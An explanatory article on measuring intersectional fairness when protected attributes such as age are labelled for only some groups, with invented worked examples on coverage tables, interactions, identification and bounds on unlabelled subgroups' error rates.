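# Intersectional fairness analysis when protected attributes are labelled for only some subgroups

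## What an intersectional fairness analysis compares, and the labels it needs

Algorithmic fairness research examines whether automated systems treat some groups of people worse than others. A protected attribute is a characteristic, such as ethnicity, sex or age, for which unequal treatment is a legal or moral concern. Fairness studies usually consider one protected attribute at a time. An intersectional fairness analysis combines two or more and compares the resulting subgroups, called cells, such as older people in ethnic group B.

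An analyst needs a label for every attribute involved to place a person in a cell, but organisations often hold some of those labels for only part of the population. Suppose one clinic serves group A and another serves group B, and the second deletes its patients' ages for privacy before the two pool their records. The pooled data would contain ages only for group A, so nobody could directly compare older and younger people in group B.

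### Error rates by group

The basic method is disaggregated evaluation, in which the analyst calculates the same performance figure separately for each group and compares the results. One example is a model that flags patients for a follow-up scan, tested on patients whose true condition later became known. The counts in this example are invented.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 1,000 | 500 |
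| With the disease, flagged | 180 | 80 |
| With the disease, not flagged | 20 | 20 |
| Without the disease, flagged | 80 | 40 |
| Without the disease, not flagged | 720 | 360 |
| Selection rate | 260 / 1,000 = 26% | 120 / 500 = 24% |
| False negative rate | 20 / 200 = 10% | 20 / 100 = 20% |
| False positive rate | 80 / 800 = 10% | 40 / 400 = 10% |

The selection rate is the share of all patients whom the model flags. The false negative rate is the share of patients with the disease whom it misses, and the false positive rate is the share of patients without the disease whom it flags. Many papers report the true positive rate, which is 100% minus the false negative rate, so the gap between two groups is the same size for both rates.

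A gap is the difference between two groups' rates. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (Tomar, 2025) uses a common definition for more than two groups, the highest rate minus the lowest. The gaps in the table are 2 percentage points for selection, 10 for false negatives and zero for false positives. All three are single-attribute gaps, since ethnicity alone defines the groups. If the main harm is a missed disease, the selection rate is the wrong figure to rely on, because it is nearly equal across groups even though the model misses sick people in group B twice as often.

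A gap is only a reason to investigate. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) show in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* that equal performance across groups is an unreliable sign of fairness, even in representative data. When health differs between groups, even the best possible predictor will generally have different error rates for each group, so a gap can appear without any defect in the model. They recommend that analysts state their assumptions about what causes the differences and adjust for those causes where possible.

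### What separate analyses miss

The legal scholar Kimberlé Crenshaw introduced the term intersectionality in *Demarginalizing the Intersection of Race and Sex* (1989), partly through American employment cases. In *DeGraffenreid v General Motors*, five Black women sued over the company's seniority system. General Motors had hired no Black women before 1964, and every Black woman it hired after 1970 lost her job in a later seniority-based layoff. The court refused to let the plaintiffs sue as Black women. It saw no sex discrimination, because the company had employed women, all of them white, for years before 1964, and it recommended merging the race claim with another lawsuit against the company. Crenshaw concluded that such courts protected Black women only where their experience coincided with that of white women or Black men.

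A statistical version of the problem has the name fairness gerrymandering, by analogy with the drawing of electoral districts. It comes from Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, who imagine a population split evenly by race and sex and a classifier that selects exactly the Black men and the white women. The selection rates are:

| | Men | Women | Men and women together |
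|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| White | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Black and white together | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Both single-attribute gaps are zero, yet the classifier selects no Black women. The example is artificial, but Kearns and colleagues also found violations of this kind after applying standard machine-learning methods to real data. According to *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), common bias-correction algorithms in later experiments often satisfied constraints on single attributes but left substantial disparities between cells.

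The gap among cells in a crossed analysis is always at least as large as the gap among groups in the separate ones, because each group's rate is a weighted average of the rates in its cells. Chance variation in small cells widens the gap further, so a larger gap in the crossed analysis calls for caution. Souligne and Subbian (2026), in *Evaluating Intersectional Fairness across Clinical Machine Learning Use Cases*, replicated a model that predicts strokes in patients with a heart rhythm disorder. In a test set of 2,383 patients, 353 of whom had a stroke, the gap in true positive rates was 1.8 points by race, 3.2 by gender and 9.4 across the four cells. Yet the disparities were about as large as random assignment of patients to cells would produce.

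### The worst cell and the interaction

With a rate for every cell, an analyst can ask which cell fares worst. It is a different question whether a cell fares worse than its attributes separately predict. The part of a cell's result that the separate effects leave unexplained is the interaction. For false negative rates by age and ethnicity, and assuming that effects add, it is:

interaction = older B − older A − younger B + younger A

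Three invented sets of false negative rates show how the two questions come apart.

| Pattern | Younger A | Older A | Younger B | Older B | Worst cell | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effects add up | 10% | 20% | 20% | 30% | Older B | 0 |
| Harm in one cell only | 10% | 10% | 10% | 30% | Older B | +20 points |
| Worst cell elsewhere | 20% | 40% | 10% | 35% | Older A | +5 points |

Where the effects add up, older people in group B have the highest rate, but the separate effects of age and ethnicity account for all of it. Where the harm is in one cell only, neither attribute makes any difference on its own. In the remaining pattern, the model misses older people in group A most often, but older people in group B still do 5 points worse than expected from the other three cells.

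The size of an interaction also depends on whether effects are assumed to add or multiply. Suppose the rate is 10% for younger people in group A, 20% for older people in group A, 20% for younger people in group B and 30% for older people in group B. Being older and belonging to group B each add 10 points to the lowest rate, which gives the 30% observed for older people in group B, so there is no interaction on the additive scale. Each also doubles the lowest rate, so the rate for older people in group B would be 40% if the effects multiplied. The actual rate is lower, which is a favourable interaction on the multiplicative scale. *Evaluating the impact of the Bolsa Familia conditional cash transfer program*, the protocol for a study of mortality in Brazil, includes tests on both scales. This seems safer, because an analyst who chooses the scale afterwards can pick the one that gives the more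 striking answer.

An interaction of zero does not show that a system is fair. Evans, Leckie and colleagues (2024), in *A tutorial for conducting intersectional multilevel analysis of individual heterogeneity*, stress that intersectionality is a framework for asking how systems such as racism and sexism work together, and that the absence of a statistical interaction neither proves nor disproves it. In health research, according to *Understanding unequal ageing*, differences between intersectional subgroups are typically large and mostly additive. When a model misses a person's disease, that person is no better off if the subgroup's miss rate could be predicted by adding the separate effects of each attribute.

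*A Survey on Intersectional Fairness in Machine Learning* (Gohar and Cheng, 2023) found that existing definitions mostly depend on how badly the most disadvantaged subgroup fares, and differ mainly in how they search for and limit the subgroups. One of them, subgroup fairness from Kearns and colleagues, multiplies the difference between a subgroup's selection rate and the overall rate by the subgroup's share of the population.

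Foulds, Islam and colleagues (2018), in *An Intersectional Definition of Fairness*, object that this multiplication understates harm to minorities. Suppose a model selects 80% of a majority and 10% of a minority. The score is 0.175 if the minority is half the population but 0.033 if it is 5%, though its members have the same 10% chance of selection in both cases. Their alternative, differential fairness, compares each outcome's probability between every pair of cells by taking the ratio. It reports the smallest ε for which all these ratios lie between e^−ε and e^ε. In this example, ε is about 2.08 (the natural logarithm of 8) whatever the minority's size. Differential fairness extends the American 80% rule, a guideline that treats a selection rate below four fifths of another group's as evidence of adverse impact.

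*On the Misalignment Between Legal Notions and Statistical Metrics of Intersectional Fairness* (Kanubala and Valera, AIES 2025) tests whether such metrics can separate additive harm from an interaction. Kanubala and Valera generated five synthetic sets of 10,000 loan decisions, with gender and race as two-valued attributes. One set had no bias, one had bias by a single attribute, one had additive bias by both, one had only an interaction term, and one had both additive bias and an interaction. They computed four metrics on each set, including subgroup unfairness and one minus the ratio of the lowest cell's approval rate to the highest.

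Additive bias produced higher scores than the interaction alone, and the combination produced the highest. When the researchers varied the strength of each kind of bias separately, every metric rose steadily with either, so a given score could come from either. They repeated the comparison with eight metrics on the predictions of trained classifiers, and some of those metrics gave scores above zero even where the data had no bias.

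The claim that the metrics respond more strongly to additive bias is less secure than other parts of this result, because it rests on one random draw per dataset and on the particular strengths chosen. The interaction-only set also departs from the paper's definition, which requires both single-attribute effects to be zero. Its interaction term changes outcomes in only one cell, which also shifts the averages for gender and race.

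However, the failure to separate the two sources can be shown without a simulation. In the table of invented false negative rates, the lowest rate is 10% and the highest is 30% both in the pattern where effects add up and in the pattern where only one cell is harmed. Any metric built from those two extremes therefore gives both patterns the same score. To calculate the interaction, an analyst needs the rates for all four cells, and so needs labels that identify all four.

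### Why labels are missing

Label coverage is the share of people in each group for whom a given attribute is recorded. The harm from low coverage depends on why the labels are missing. Statisticians classify these reasons using a scheme Donald Rubin proposed in 1976. *Graphical Models for Processing Missing Data* (Mohan and Pearl, 2018) illustrates the scheme with a study that takes students' age and gender from school records and asks them for their weight.

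Some students lose their questionnaires by accident, so their weights are missing completely at random. The loss is unrelated to any characteristic, so the remaining students are a random subset of the whole. This makes the study's estimates less precise but doesn't bias them.

Suppose instead that teenagers of certain ages refuse to answer out of rebelliousness. The recorded weights then don't represent the whole school, but among students of the same age, those who refuse resemble those who answer. The researcher can therefore estimate the distribution of weights at each age from the answers and combine these estimates using the students' known ages. This case is called "missing at random". The name misleads many people because the missingness follows a pattern, but the term only requires that recorded data explain that pattern.

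Obese students may also withhold their weight because they are obese. The data are then missing not at random, meaning that whether a value is absent depends on the value itself, even among students whose recorded data are the same. The same would happen to age labels if older applicants left their age blank for fear of discrimination.

Analysts usually have to argue for one of these descriptions using what they know about how the records were made. One assumption is that the recorded data explain why values are missing. Bhaskaran and Smeeth (2014), in *What is the difference between missing completely at random and missing at random?*, call this assumption fundamentally untestable, because a test would need the missing values. Mohan and Pearl show, however, that a slightly stricter version has consequences that analysts can check against data, though passing such a check does not establish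 the assumption.

A structural gap occurs when an attribute is recorded for nobody in some group, like age in group B of the pooled clinics. Under Rubin's classification, these data can qualify as "missing at random", the condition that standard software for filling in missing values assumes, because ethnicity is recorded and fully explains which ages are missing. But the method that worked in the school needs some students of each age to have answered. Mohan and Pearl state the general requirement that there be some recorded cases for all combinations of variables, since the missing values can otherwise be arbitrary. In the formal version given in *What Is a Good Imputation Under MAR Missingness?* (2024), the distribution of a missing variable can be recovered only for combinations of the other variables that occur among the recorded cases. Group B has no recorded ages, so software that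 fills them in must borrow a pattern from group A or from an outside source.

### Unidentified and imprecise quantities

A quantity is identified if an unlimited amount of the available kind of data would determine it. Group B's overall false negative rate is identified. In the invented counts, the model missed 20 of the 100 people in group B who had the disease, and more records would make the estimate of that rate more precise. The rate for older people in group B is not identified. If half of those 100 people are older, the misses could be split evenly, for a rate of 20% at both ages, or they could be 2 younger and 18 older people, for rates of 4% and 36%. Ten times as many records without ages would still be consistent with either split. The interaction is not identified either, because its formula includes both of group B's cells.

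Even when a subgroup's miss rate is identified, the estimate can be imprecise if the subgroup is small. Suppose 40 of group A's 200 patients with the disease are older and the model missed 8 of them. Their miss rate is 20%, but a 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 10% to 35%. With 4,000 such older patients and the same rate, the interval would run from about 19% to 21%.

The distinction goes back to the economist Tjalling Koopmans, who introduced the term identification in 1949. Manski (2022), in *Identification and Statistical Decision Theory*, explains that more observations reduce statistical imprecision, but an identification problem can be resolved only with stronger assumptions or a different kind of data. For group B, that would mean obtaining some ages.

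Estimates for a subgroup can be imprecise even when the labels are complete. In *Moore v Hughes Helicopters*, another of Crenshaw's cases, the court would not let a Black woman represent all women or all Black employees, so she had to prove discrimination from figures on Black women alone. The employer's records identified these women, but there were too few of them for a statistical case. Each added attribute divides the data into smaller subgroups. In their tutorial, Evans and colleagues divide a simulated health survey of 33,000 people by five attributes into 384 subgroups, some with fewer than ten people.

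Even which cell is worst can change between runs of the same audit. Tomar ran repeated fairness audits on American census data with complete race and sex labels, excluding cells with fewer than 25 people. When two runs differed only in their random seed, which also determined the sample of people, they had different worst cells 58.4% of the time.

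## Finding out which comparisons the labels allow

An analyst should list the comparisons that matter before looking at which labels exist. Wang (2025), in *Identities are not Interchangeable*, observes that researchers often choose which attribute to analyse based on which labels they have. Comparisons that the labels rule out are then left out of the plan, and nobody notices that they are missing.

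### An invented example

This example and its numbers are invented. An employer uses a model to screen job applicants and tests it on 2,000 people whom human assessors have judged qualified. The metric is the false negative rate, the share of these people whom the model rejects. The employer knows everyone's ethnicity but has ages only for group A.

| | Qualified applicants | Wrongly rejected | Rate |
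|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, younger | 1,200 | 120 | 10% |
| Group A, older | 400 | 64 | 16% |
| Group A, all ages | 1,600 | 184 | 11.5% |
| Group B, age unknown | 400 | 72 | 18% |

The employer wants to know whether older people in group B fare worst, and whether they fare worse than age and ethnicity separately predict.

### The coverage table

Age coverage in this example is 1,600 out of 2,000, or 80%. It would also be 80% if a fifth of the ages were missing in each group, but then 320 people in group B would have an age and the analyst could estimate all four cells. Because the overall figure is the same in both situations, it cannot reveal a structural gap. The analyst needs the coverage of each attribute within each group of every other attribute:

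| Among | Ethnicity known | Age known |
|---|---|---|
| Group A (1,600) | – | 100% |
| Group B (400) | – | 0% |
| Younger people (1,200) | 100% | – |
| Older people (400) | 100% | – |
| People of unknown age (400) | 100% | – |
| Everyone (2,000) | 100% | 80% |

The gap appears only in the row for group B. An analyst who checked the ethnicity labels within each age group, but not the age labels within each ethnic group, would miss it.

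For each pair of attributes, the analyst then counts the people in every combination, with a separate column for unknown values:

| | Younger | Older | Age unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 1,200 | 400 | 0 |
| Group B | 0 | 0 | 400 |

The column for unknown ages is needed to interpret the zeros. Group B has 400 people of unknown age, so its zeros mean that labels are missing. If the employer knew every age, a zero would mean that the sample contained no such people. For cells that combine three attributes, the analyst has to count the people who have all three labels, because one part of a dataset may contain sex and age while another contains sex and ethnicity.

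The counts should include only the people used to calculate the metric. A false negative rate is calculated from qualified applicants, and an employer that knows the ages of most applicants might still not know the age of any qualified applicant in one group.

Standard summaries of missing data may not show that an attribute is missing for an entire subgroup. *4.1 Missing data pattern*, part of Stef van Buuren's online textbook, describes a function that counts, for each pair of variables, how many people have both values, only one, or neither. In the example, 1,600 people have both ethnicity and age recorded, 400 have only ethnicity, and nobody is missing ethnicity. These counts don't show that the 400 make up the whole of group B.

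The textbook also defines a "proportion of usable cases", which helps analysts choose variables for predicting missing values. For predicting age from ethnicity, it is the share of people with missing ages whose ethnicity is known. In the example this is 400 out of 400, the best possible score, even though nobody in group B has a known age. The statistic treats ethnicity as a single variable, so it doesn't show when one ethnic group has no known ages.

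Pair counts do detect when ages are in one file and ethnicities in another, with few or no people in both. *Beyond Internal Data* (2025) proposes a method for separate sources with limited overlap. If no person has both labels, none of the four cells can be formed, though each file may still be enough to measure the gap for its own attribute.

It is hard to tell how many cases have two usable labels from the totals for each label alone. In *Anterior's Approach to Fairness Evaluation of Automated Prior Authorization System*, Selvaraj, Mahmoud and Iravane (2026) audited their company's system, which recommends either approving a medical treatment for insurance cover or passing the request to a human reviewer. Of 7,166 cases, they could use 6,786 to compare age groups, 1,929 to compare socioeconomic groups and 920 to compare white and non-white patients. Only 380 cases were unusable for age,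 so at least 540 of the 920 cases with a usable race label also had a usable age. For race and socioeconomic status, the number of cases with both labels usable could be anything from 0 to 920. An analyst would have to count those cases directly to find out whether that comparison is possible.

### What can and cannot be calculated

With the labels in the invented example, the analyst can calculate two of the gaps:

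| Comparison | Result |
|---|---|
| Group B against group A, all ages | 18% − 11.5% = 6.5 points |
| Older against younger people in group A | 16% − 10% = 6 points |
| Older against younger people in group B | Not identified |
| Group B against group A at the same age | Not identified |
| Older against younger people in both groups together | Not identified |
| Interaction of age and ethnicity | Not identified |

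The 6.5-point ethnic gap is a reasonable measure of how much the model's rejection rates differ between the two groups, but the analyst can't adjust it for age. If group B has a larger share of older people than group A, some of the gap may come from that age difference.

Group B's rate is a weighted average of the rates in its two cells:

18% = (1 − p) × younger B + p × older B

Here p is the share of group B's 400 people who are older, and "younger B" and "older B" are the two cells' rejection rates. This is one equation with three unknowns. Suppose a reliable outside source established that a quarter of group B's qualified applicants are older, as in group A. Two unknowns would remain, and many pairs of rates would fit. Three of them are:

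| Younger B | Older B | Interaction | Age gap in both groups together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 36% | +18 points | 9.6 points |
| 18% | 18% | −6 points | 4.8 points |
| 20% | 12% | −14 points | 3.2 points |

If older people in group B have a 36% rejection rate, theirs is by far the highest of any cell. If their rate is 12%, it is lower than the rate for older people in group A. So even the sign of the interaction is unknown. The equation does rule out some values, since no rate can be below 0% or above 100%.

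### Dropping people without a label

Many analysts never see this problem because their software drops anyone who is missing a value for any variable in the analysis. This method is called complete-case analysis. According to *A comparison of missing data approaches for linear regression*, it is the most common approach to incomplete data and the default in most software. In the invented example, it deletes all 400 people in group B. The analyst then finds an age gap of 6 points among the remaining 1,600 and may report it as the model's overall age gap, although it describes only group A. The gap for both groups together could be 3.2 or 9.6 points, as the table of possible rates shows. The overall rejection rate also falls, from 12.8% to 11.5%, because the model rejects people in group B more often than people in group A.

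*Accounting for missing data in statistical analyses* lists conditions under which complete-case analysis gives an unbiased estimate of an effect in a regression. One is that missingness depends on the characteristic under study, and possibly on other variables in the model, but not on the outcome. The example appears to meet this condition, since ages are missing because of ethnicity and not because of rejection. However, the guarantee also requires a correctly specified model. A model with a single age effect for both groups is correct only if age and ethnicity don't interact on the scale that the model uses, so an analyst who used one would be assuming the answer to the employer's question.

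Some analysts keep people with missing labels in the analysis by treating "unknown" as its own category. Selvaraj and colleagues did this when they adjusted one comparison for another attribute. In the invented example, however, "age unknown" and "group B" are the same 400 people, so a regression could not separate the two. Selvaraj and colleagues also repeated their adjusted analyses with complete cases only. When the adjustment included race, the estimates of the age and socioeconomic gaps became less certain, and some confidence intervals extended beyond the company's 5-point tolerance.

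*Fairness and Missing Values* (Martínez-Plumed, Ferri and colleagues, 2019) found that the most common fairness toolkits of the time either removed rows or columns with missing values or expected users to have done so already. In the invented example, removing the age column would keep group B but make every age comparison impossible. The researchers also found that in three well-known datasets, on incomes, reoffending and survival on the *Titanic*, the rows with missing values were usually fairer than the rest. Deleting them would have made those datasets look less fair than they were. In the invented example, deletion hides a disparity instead, so analysts can't assume they know which way it will skew the results.

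A safer practice is to use everyone who has the labels needed for each comparison and to state who they are. The ethnic gap is then calculated from all 2,000 applicants, and the age gap from the 1,600 in group A.

### How the gaps arise

Why labels are missing affects whether anyone can supply them. An organisation that withheld labels it still holds could release them or run the comparison itself, but labels that nobody collected would take new work to obtain. Published studies often omit this information. *Algorithmic Bias in AI-Based Diagnostic Models*, a review of 87 studies, found that 30% documented where their demographic data came from and 22% reported an intersectional analysis.

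*A Step Toward More Inclusive People Annotations for Fairness* (Schumann, Ricco and colleagues, 2021) describes MIAP, a dataset for testing whether image-recognition systems work equally well for different people. Annotators drew a box around each person in 100,000 photographs and labelled the person's apparent age range and gender presentation. In the released version, the researchers set gender presentation to "unknown" for everyone labelled young, as a precaution against anyone using the data to build gender or age classifiers. An analyst can therefore compare feminine- and masculine-presenting people in the middle and older age ranges, but not among the young.

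The removal of young people's gender labels is barely visible in the overall figures. Of 454,331 boxes, 60% had a gender label before the researchers removed any. Only 28,806 boxes, about 6%, were labelled "young", so the removal can't have reduced overall coverage below about 54%. The released data mark these young people's gender as "unknown", the label already used for people whose gender presentation the annotators could not judge. A user needs the documentation to learn that for young people the label reflects a decision about privacy and misuse.

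**Recording that depends on the group.** Record keepers sometimes collect more about one group than another. The American census of 1800 had the same pattern as the invented example. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Decennial Census of Population and Housing Questionnaires & Instructions*, officials counted free white males and females in five age bands each, but recorded only household totals for other free people and for enslaved people. A historian can therefore use that census to compare age groups among free white people, but not among Black people. In 1790, the Bureau records, officials divided only free white males by age.

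The difference in labelling between groups is usually only partial. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues suggest that members of protected groups may be reluctant to give information that others could use against them, and that organisations may collect data on minorities less systematically. *Imputation Strategies Under Clinical Presence* describes group-specific patterns of missing data in medicine. In the invented example, if 5% of group B (20 people) had given an age, the analyst could form both cells, but each would be small, and those 20 people might not resemble the other 380.

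A coverage table also cannot count people who never entered the dataset. MIAP replaced earlier annotations in which annotators drew boxes only for the most specific labels attached to a photograph. If the labels were "person" and "woman", they drew boxes around the women but not the men, so the men had no row in the data. Schumann and colleagues found people without boxes in about 30% of the photographs they re-examined, and these photographs were more strongly associated with feminine-presenting people than with masculine-presenting ones.

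**Pooled sources.** Datasets from several institutions often contain different attributes. Moroianu, Bluethgen and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Performance, Robustness, and Fairness of Radiographic AI Models*, tested disease classifiers on chest X-rays from five sources. The available records determined which subgroups they analysed in each:

| Source | Sex and race or ethnicity | Sex and age |
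|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR | Yes | Yes |
| CheXpert | Yes | Yes |
| NIH | No | Yes |
| PadChest | No | Yes |
| VinDr | No | No |

In VinDr, more than 83% of patients lacked a sex label, an age label or both. If an analyst merged the five sources and dropped everyone without a race label, the results could cover only the sources that had race labels. A coverage table for pooled data should therefore treat the source as another attribute. The table can also reveal possible comparisons that nobody has made. The researchers' selection from MIMIC-CXR included each patient's age, sex and race, so they could have formed subgroups by age and race, but they reported only age with sex and race with sex.

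The source of the data matters even where labels are complete. In *Who Does Your Algorithm Fail?*, Parikh, Das and Feragen (2025) audited software that outlines breast tumours, using 1,506 scans from four cohorts and analysing only attributes with complete coverage. The share of outlines that scored high on one quality measure differed between ethnic groups by 3 percentage points overall but by 10 points within one cohort. Some of the difference between these two gaps may be due to chance, because ethnic groups within a single cohort can be small. Asian patients, for example, made up only 5.7% of the pooled scans.

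Similar gaps occur in datasets of human judgements about whether AI outputs are safe. Developers use these ratings to train and test models, and researchers use them to check whether raters from different backgrounds agree. Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026), in *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, searched 1,062 candidate records and found only eight datasets with both demographic and geographic information about raters. All eight include age and gender, and six include ethnicity, but one of the two without ethnicity is by far the largest, with about 4,300 raters. Based on rounded counts, only about half of the raters across the eight datasets have an ethnicity label, so anyone who pooled the datasets and kept only complete cases would lose the other half.

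Two sources may also label the same attribute with different categories. Saakyan and colleagues found that some datasets have a single "Asian" category where others separate South and East Asian raters, and that some give exact ages while others give age bands. The analyst can merge the finer categories into the coarser ones, which leaves fewer cells to compare, but not if nobody defined the categories. *Understanding the Representation and Representativeness of Age in AI Data Sets* (2021) found age labels in only 6 of the 31 face datasets its researchers downloaded, and one of those six labelled people only "young" or "old" without giving an age for either.

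Labels can be complete and still allow no comparison if everyone falls into the same group. *AfriBED* (Sikasote, Suleman and Buys, 2026) presents a dataset for testing speech recognition in Bemba and Nyanja, two languages spoken in Zambia. The researchers first surveyed 359 students, all of whom identified as Black and were between 18 and 25 years old, and recruited most of the speakers from the respondents. Every speaker in such a sample can have an age and race label, but there is no older group to compare with the younger one. The researchers therefore limited the dataset's attributes to gender and whether someone was a native speaker of the language. All four combinations of these attributes are present for both languages, though the smallest group has only nine speakers. An age comparison would require recruiting older speakers rather than keeping better records.

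According to *Assessing Intersectional Bias in Representations of Pre-Trained Image Recognition Models* (2025), every image in FairFace, a collection of face photographs, is labelled for race, age and gender, and the 7 racial, 9 age and 2 gender categories form 126 cells. The largest cell, white women aged 20 to 29, has 2,972 images. The smallest, Middle Eastern women over 70, has 22, so an analyst can calculate only an imprecise error rate for them.

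## Bounding the error rates of unlabelled subgroups

In the invented hiring example, the model wrongly rejected 72 of group B's 400 qualified applicants, or 18%. An analyst who does not know these applicants' ages can still calculate bounds on the rejection rates for the older and younger ones. The bounds are the lowest and highest rates consistent with the data and any stated assumptions.

### Limits from the weighted average

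Some conclusions need no outside information. Group B's 18% rejection rate is an average over its older and younger members, so at least one of those two cells has a rate of 18% or more. Both of group A's rates are lower, at 10% for younger people and 16% for older people. The cell with the highest rejection rate among these 2,000 applicants is therefore in group B, though it could be either the older or the younger one.

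The analyst can set tighter bounds if outside statistics give group B's age distribution. Suppose again that 25% of its qualified applicants are older, or 100 older people and 300 younger ones. If all 72 rejected people were older, the older cell's rate would be 72% and the younger cell's would be 0%. If they were all younger, the older cell's rate would be 0% and the younger cell's would be 24%. The older cell's rate is therefore between 0% and 72%, and the younger cell's is between 0% and 24%.

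For an overall rejection rate r and an older share p, both written as fractions, the limits for the older cell are:

lowest = the larger of 0 and (r − (1 − p)) / p

highest = the smaller of 1 and r / p

The value is highest when as many of the rejections as possible are of older people, and lowest when as many as possible are of younger people. The lowest value is above zero only when rejections outnumber younger people.

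Group B has three times as many younger people as older ones, so every 3 points added to the older cell's rate take 1 point off the younger cell's. The age gap in group B can therefore range from −24 points (0% for older people and 24% for younger) to +72 points. Subtracting group A's gap of 6 points gives an interaction between −30 and +66 points.

These limits depend heavily on the assumed share of older people:

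| Older share of group B | Older B | Younger B |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 0% to 100% | 3.5% to 21% |
| 25% | 0% to 72% | 0% to 24% |
| 35% | 0% to 51% | 0% to 28% |

With a 15% share there are only 60 older people, so all of them could be among the 72 people the model rejected. At least 12 of the rejected people must be younger, so the younger cell's lower limit rises above zero. An analyst who knows only that the share is between 15% and 35% has to use the widest limits, which for the older cell run from 0% to 100%.

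The share also has to describe the people over whom the error rate is calculated. A census may report that 25% of group B's adults are older, but older adults may apply for jobs less often, and assessors may judge a different proportion of them qualified.

Social scientists face the same problem when they try to learn about individuals from figures for whole areas, which they call ecological inference. Typically, they want to estimate how each racial group voted when only precinct totals are public. Otis Dudley Duncan and Beverly Davis introduced the method of bounds for this problem in 1953. Tam Cho and Manski (2008), in *Cross-Level/Ecological Inference*, reproduce Duncan and Davis's example of 409,853 employed women in Chicago in 1940, of whom 27,601 were nonwhite and 33,674 worked in domestic service. Even if every nonwhite woman worked in domestic service, at least 6,073 white women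 must have too. The share of white women in domestic service was therefore between 1.6% and 8.8%, but the share of nonwhite women could be anything from 0% to 100%.

The bounds were narrow for the large group but too wide to be useful for the small one. This is a serious drawback for intersectional analysis, where the smaller group often matters most.

### Adding assumptions

An analyst can narrow the bounds by assuming something about group B. Tam Cho and Manski describe a continuum that runs from few assumptions, credible conclusions and wide ranges to strong assumptions and a single number. The following table applies several assumptions to the employer's data, with a 25% older share throughout:

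| Assumption about group B | Younger B | Older B | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% to 24% | 0% to 72% | −30 to +66 points |
| Older people fare no better than younger people | 0% to 18% | 18% to 72% | −6 to +66 points |
| The age gap is within 6 points of group A's | 15% to 18% | 18% to 27% | −6 to +6 points |
| The age gap is 6 points, as in group A | 16.5% | 22.5% | 0 |
| The older rate is 1.6 times the younger rate, as in group A | 15.7% | 25.0% | +3.4 points |

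**Older people fare no better.** If the older cell's rate is at least as high as the younger cell's, it can't be below the group's average of 18%. Elzayn, Goldin and colleagues give the general form of this result in *Monotone Ecological Inference* (2025) and credit it to Manski. Under this assumption, older people in group B have the highest rate of the four cells, or share it with younger people in group B, which answers one of the employer's questions. But that answer mostly restates the assumption, because the analyst already knew that the worst cell was in group B. The data still don't show whether older people in group B do worse than age and ethnicity separately predict.

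If the 6-point gap between age groups in group A also holds here, the younger cell's rate is 18% minus a quarter of 6 points, or 16.5%, and the older cell's is 22.5%. If group A's ratio of 1.6 holds instead, the group's average is 0.75 + 0.25 × 1.6 = 1.15 times the younger cell's rate, so the younger rate is 15.7% and the older rate is 25.0%.

Both versions assume away the interaction that the employer wanted to measure. If the analyst fills in the missing rates using the 6-point gap, the additive interaction will always be zero, whatever the true rate for older people in group B. Filling them in using the ratio and then testing for an additive interaction gives a false finding of +3.4 points, which comes entirely from the assumption.

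These figures depend less on the assumed population share than the bounds do. With the 6-point gap, the older cell's rate falls from 23.1% to 21.9% as the older share of group B rises from 15% to 35%, but this stability is not evidence that the assumption is right.

**A limited difference from group A.** A more cautious analyst could assume that the age gap in group B is similar, but not necessarily identical, to group A's. If 25% of group B are older, the older cell's rate is 22.5% plus three quarters of the interaction. Older people in group B therefore have the highest rate of any cell unless the interaction is below −6 points, which would mean that they have a lower rate than younger people in group B. Reporting this threshold seems the most useful way to present such an assumption, because readers can judge whether so large a departure from group A is plausible.

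Two exact assumptions can fit the same data equally well and still give very different answers. Tam Cho and Manski illustrate this with two precincts, in which 60% and 51% of voters chose the Democrat. If each racial group supported the Democrat at the same rate in both precincts, the vote totals and racial composition imply that 19% of Black voters and 78% of white voters did so. If race made no difference within a precinct, 60% of each group chose the Democrat in the first precinct and 51% in the second.

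### Using other recorded information

Bounds often become narrower when the analyst divides the group by something else on record. Suppose that group B's applicants sought either trainee or senior jobs, and that outside statistics give the age distribution for each. The totals are the same as before:

| Job | Older | Younger | Rejected | Older people among the rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trainee | 10 | 290 | 42 | 0 to 10 |
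| Senior | 90 | 10 | 30 | 20 to 30 |
| Both | 100 | 300 | 72 | 20 to 40 |

Only 10 younger people applied for senior jobs, so at least 20 of the 30 people rejected for those jobs were older. The older cell's rate must now be between 20% and 40%, instead of between 0% and 72%, and the younger cell's must be between 10.7% and 17.3%. Older people in group B therefore have the highest rate of any cell. This conclusion requires no assumption about how age affects rejection. The interaction could still be anything from −3.3 to +23.3 points.

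Assuming that older people fare no better than younger people within each job has a larger effect here than it did without the job data. It raises the older cell's lower limit to 28.4%, because at least 14% of older trainee applicants and 30% of older senior applicants must have been rejected. The interaction must then be positive, between +7.9 and +23.3 points, although its sign was not assumed. Part of it may reflect the jobs people applied for. Older people in group B mostly sought senior jobs, which had a higher rejection rate, and the pattern in group A could be different.

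Elzayn and colleagues studied Covid-19 vaccination and political party in 3,115 American counties. They had each county's vaccination rate and Republican vote share, but no national data linking individuals' vaccination status to their party. They assumed that the difference in vaccination rates between parties within a county had the same sign as the difference between people of the same party in more and less Republican counties. Records for about a million people, linked to voter registration, supported this assumption.

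The resulting bounds were 61% to 81% for Democrats and 33% to 56% for Republicans. The bounds on the difference were about 67% narrower than those from the method of bounds alone, which had not ruled out equal rates. The individual records were not representative enough to estimate the national rates, but they helped justify the assumed signs. An employer might similarly use a few known ages in group B to help justify the signs it assumes.

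### Two datasets that share only a proxy

Kallus, Mao and Zhou (2019), in *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination*, give a general version of this approach. The analyst has two datasets. One contains decisions, true outcomes and some other variables, and the other contains those same variables and the protected attribute. A lender, for example, might have loan decisions with surnames and postcodes, while census data link surnames and postcodes to race. The shared variables are proxies, like job type in the employer's data. The analyst can't match individuals across the datasets, so nobody's decision appears alongside their protected attribute.

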